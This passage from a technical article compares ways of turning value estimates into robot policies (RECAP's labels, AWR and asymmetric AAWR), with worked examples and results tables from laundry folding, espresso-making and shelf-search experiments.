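This reweights mu by P(positive|s,a). If that probability never decreases as the true advantage grows, the theorem on increasing weights guarantees the exact policy is at least as good as mu. With exact advantages, the weight is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, so RECAP has the same target policy as the binary filter in CRR.

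When the advantages are noisy, the label is noisy too. In the mug example with single returns, successful grips get a positive label and failed ones a negative label, so half of the wraps and nine tenths of the hooks are positive. The labelled policy then hooks 37.5% of the time, about the same as AWR with single returns at lambda = 0.25. RECAP can sharpen the policy at run time. Training leaves the label out 30% of the time, so the network also learns the unlabelled policy, and RECAP can raise the ratio between the labelled and unlabelled policies to a power. With a power of 2, the robot would hook 52% of the time. Amin and colleagues use powers of 1.5 to 2.5 in some cases but found that high powers led to overly aggressive movements, so they mostly control sharpness through the threshold.

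If labels and binary weights lead to the same ideal policy, any difference between them must come from how a real network learns. A weighted loss nearly ignores examples with low weights. With labels, a bad grasp still helps train the network to recognise shirts, cups and the robot's arms, and the network associates the movement with the negative label. This also answers the objection that positive weights can only make bad actions more likely, because labels raise the probability of a bad action under the negative label, which the robot never uses. States that occur only once are still a problem. If the data contain only a negative example for a state, the policy conditioned on the positive label has to generalise from similar states.

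### Weights and labels on the same laundry

Amin and colleagues compared RECAP with AWR on folding T-shirts and shorts. A fold counts as a success if the robot finishes it correctly within 200 seconds, and throughput is successes per hour. All methods used the same robot data and the same advantages from the value function. AWR reached a reasonable success rate, but its policy was much slower than RECAP's and had far lower throughput. It also struggled to improve on the model the robots started practice with, which the team had trained with labels and then fine-tuned on demonstrations. A variant of PPO, a common online policy-gradient method, also did much worse than RECAP. It needed a very tight limit on the size of each update to train stably on old data.

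The comparison partly favours AWR, because some of the data came from improved policies that RECAP had already produced. But part of the gap may come from pretraining rather than the loss, because AWR started from a model pretrained without labels, while RECAP started from one that had learned the labels on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

The way RECAP scales values could also explain slowness in particular. It divides them by the length of the longest episode of each task, so they lie between -1 and 0. If the longest episode lasts 200 seconds, a movement that saves one second has an advantage of 0.005. At lambda = 0.05, its weight is only 10% higher than that of an average movement, while a movement that causes a failure may get almost no weight. The policy would therefore learn to avoid failures but would hardly learn to move faster. A temperature of about 0.002 would give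 the faster movement ten times the weight, but an error of only 0.02 in the value estimate would then change a weight by a factor of about 10,000.

RECAP sets its threshold by percentile, so the scale of the advantages does not affect it. Amin and colleagues counted about 40% of the data as positive on most tasks, but only about 10% for shirts and shorts, where the demonstrations gave a reliable but slow policy. A percentile rule could also set AWR's weights, and testing AWR with rank-based weights would help separate the effect of scaling from the effect of keeping all the data. The laundry result is also limited to one way of using advantages, and the prizewinning garment-folding system mentioned earlier got good results with exponential weights.

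### Rounds of practice

RECAP collects new data between rounds of training, so it is not strictly offline. After the model is fine-tuned on demonstrations for a task, the robot tries the task, a person marks each attempt as a success or failure, and the next round trains on all the data collected so far. On some tasks an operator can also take over when the robot is making a mistake. RECAP labels the operator's corrections as positive regardless of the value function's estimate, assuming that the operator acts well. Each round restarts training from the pretrained model to avoid drift.

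| Task | Practice data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no corrections | Success above 90% after one round; throughput up 50% after two |
| Box assembly | Two rounds of 600 attempts and 360 with corrections | Throughput dropped at first, then doubled in the second round |
| Espresso | One round of 414 attempts and 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
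| Varied laundry | 450 attempts and 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled; failures roughly halved |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar up | Two rounds of 600 attempts | 97% success |

The gains are relative to the model after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and they reflect the whole process, including fresh data and human corrections, not just the step that turns values into a policy. A conference version, *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), adds a test that leaves out the robot's own attempts. The laundry policy got worse without them, so practice contributed something that the demonstrations and corrections did not. The paper also reports that a round takes about 200 hours of computation on a high-end graphics processor, with a range of 20 to 520.

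Repeated rounds of AWR improve the behaviour policy. Practice with an improved policy makes good actions more common in the data, so the next target policy can stay closer to that data. But the value function also describes a mixture of demonstrators and earlier policies, and errors in it can affect which actions the robot tries next.

### A critic with extra sensors

Robots often cannot see everything that affects whether they succeed. An arm with a camera only on its wrist may have to search a shelf before it can pick up a toy. *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* trains such a robot with asymmetric advantage-weighted regression (AAWR). During training, the critic gets extra information, such as the object's true position or an outline of it in the image, while the policy gets only what the robot will have at run time. The loss is the same as AWR's, except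 that the advantage in the exponent is computed with the extra information.

The critic receives the extra information because a critic that bootstraps from partial views does not converge to the correct values. The same view can come from different situations with different futures, and the paper proves that the values of partial views then fail to satisfy the equations used to train the critic. Values that also depend on the full state do satisfy these equations.

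The paper also presents the AAWR loss as equivalent to maximising the informed advantage under the usual KL limit, for a policy that sees only the partial view, but the two are not exactly equivalent. The policy cannot distinguish the hidden situations, so the solution to the constrained problem exponentiates their average advantage. The loss instead averages the exponentials, which favours risky guesses for the same reason that single returns do.

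Suppose a toy is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Reaching to the correct side is worth 1, reaching to the wrong side is worth 0, and looking first is worth 0.9. The data contain each of the three actions equally often. At lambda = 0.1, the exact solution looks first 96% of the time, but the policy trained with the AAWR loss does so only 27% of the time, less often than in the data. This happens because the informed critic is given the toy's position, so it assigns a high advantage to a lucky reach. At lambda = 1 the difference almost disappears, with 43% for the exact solution and 40% for AAWR. A high temperature therefore helps preserve the search behaviour that AAWR is meant to teach.

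In the experiments, the extra information helped despite this bias. In one test, a small arm had to pick up an object without a camera, using only its joint angles and an estimate of the object's starting position. It learned from 100 imperfect demonstrations, and two of the policies then practised for another 1,200 steps.

| Method | Grasped the object | Picked it up |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 47% | 41% |
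| AWR, offline | 65% | 62% |
| AWR, after practice | 71% | 55% |
| AAWR, offline | 88% | 71% |
| AAWR, after practice | 94% | 89% |

AWR beat cloning by 21 points offline, and AAWR, which gives the critic extra sensor data, added 9 more. Most of the benefit of the extra data appeared during practice, when AAWR gained 18 points and AWR lost 7. After practice, the AAWR policy also tried again at the original location if the object slipped. The extra sensors helped even in a simulated task where the camera showed the object clearly, possibly because the critic did not first have to learn to find the object in the image.

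The harder tests used a larger arm that had to search shelves and cabinets with its wrist camera. Pi_0, an earlier general-purpose robot model, took over to grasp the target once a detector had found it in the image. All the learned search policies were trained offline on the same demonstrations, roughly 30 to 150 per scene. The table shows averages over four scenes, and the search score measures whether the robot found the object, approached it and kept it in view.

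| Search method | Search score | Object grasped | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAWR | 81 | 45% | 38 |
| AWR | 57 | 17% | 42 |
| Cloning | 34 | 17% | 77 |
| Fixed route past every hiding place | 73 | 35% | 173 |
| pi_0 alone | 29 | 20% | 256 |

AWR searched better than cloning but led to no more successful grasps, because the robot often found the object and then failed to keep it in view. AAWR did better on both measures. The fixed route came closest to AAWR and had a slightly higher grasping rate in one of the four scenes, but it took more than four times as many steps. These policies learned only to search, so a grasp could still fail because of pi_0.

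In the simulated version of the problem, copying an expert that has the extra information was not enough. The expert knew where the object was, so it went straight there and never needed to look around. A policy trained to imitate it learned to move to the middle of the workspace, and its success rate levelled off at 80% because it missed objects in the corners. AAWR learned to scan the workspace and reached 100% after further practice.

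### Small trials and human judges

Robot trials give less precise comparisons than benchmarks. The percentages for the shelf searches are consistent with about 18 to 20 attempts per scene, so one extra success changes a score by about 5 points. In the most cluttered scene, the gap between AAWR's 50% and AWR's 40% may be only two successes. AAWR's higher grasping rate in all four scenes is much more convincing than the gap in any one of them.

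The reward also depends on human judgement, whereas a simulator computes it by a fixed rule. For RECAP, raters judge several aspects of each attempt, such as the quality of a fold or damage to a box, and the researchers combine these judgements into one success label. They use this label both to train the value function and to calculate the reported success rate, so a systematic error by the raters would bias training and evaluation in the same direction.

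Good settings are also harder to find on a robot. Simulated comparisons of AWR and DDPG+BC covered dozens of learning rates and constraint strengths, but every extra setting on a real robot needs new attempts and human time. This is a disadvantage for methods that are sensitive to their settings, as AWR was in the language-model test. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that they chose RECAP's thresholds and its treatment of corrections because these worked, and that more systematic tests would be useful. Their robots still need people to reset the scene between attempts.

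These costs affect which methods companies choose. In a later post, Physical Intelligence describes RECAP as a way to broadly improve performance on long tasks by collecting data at large scale. For delicate movements, it introduces RL tokens, a method in which a lightweight policy learns from minutes or hours of practice while the large model stays unchanged.
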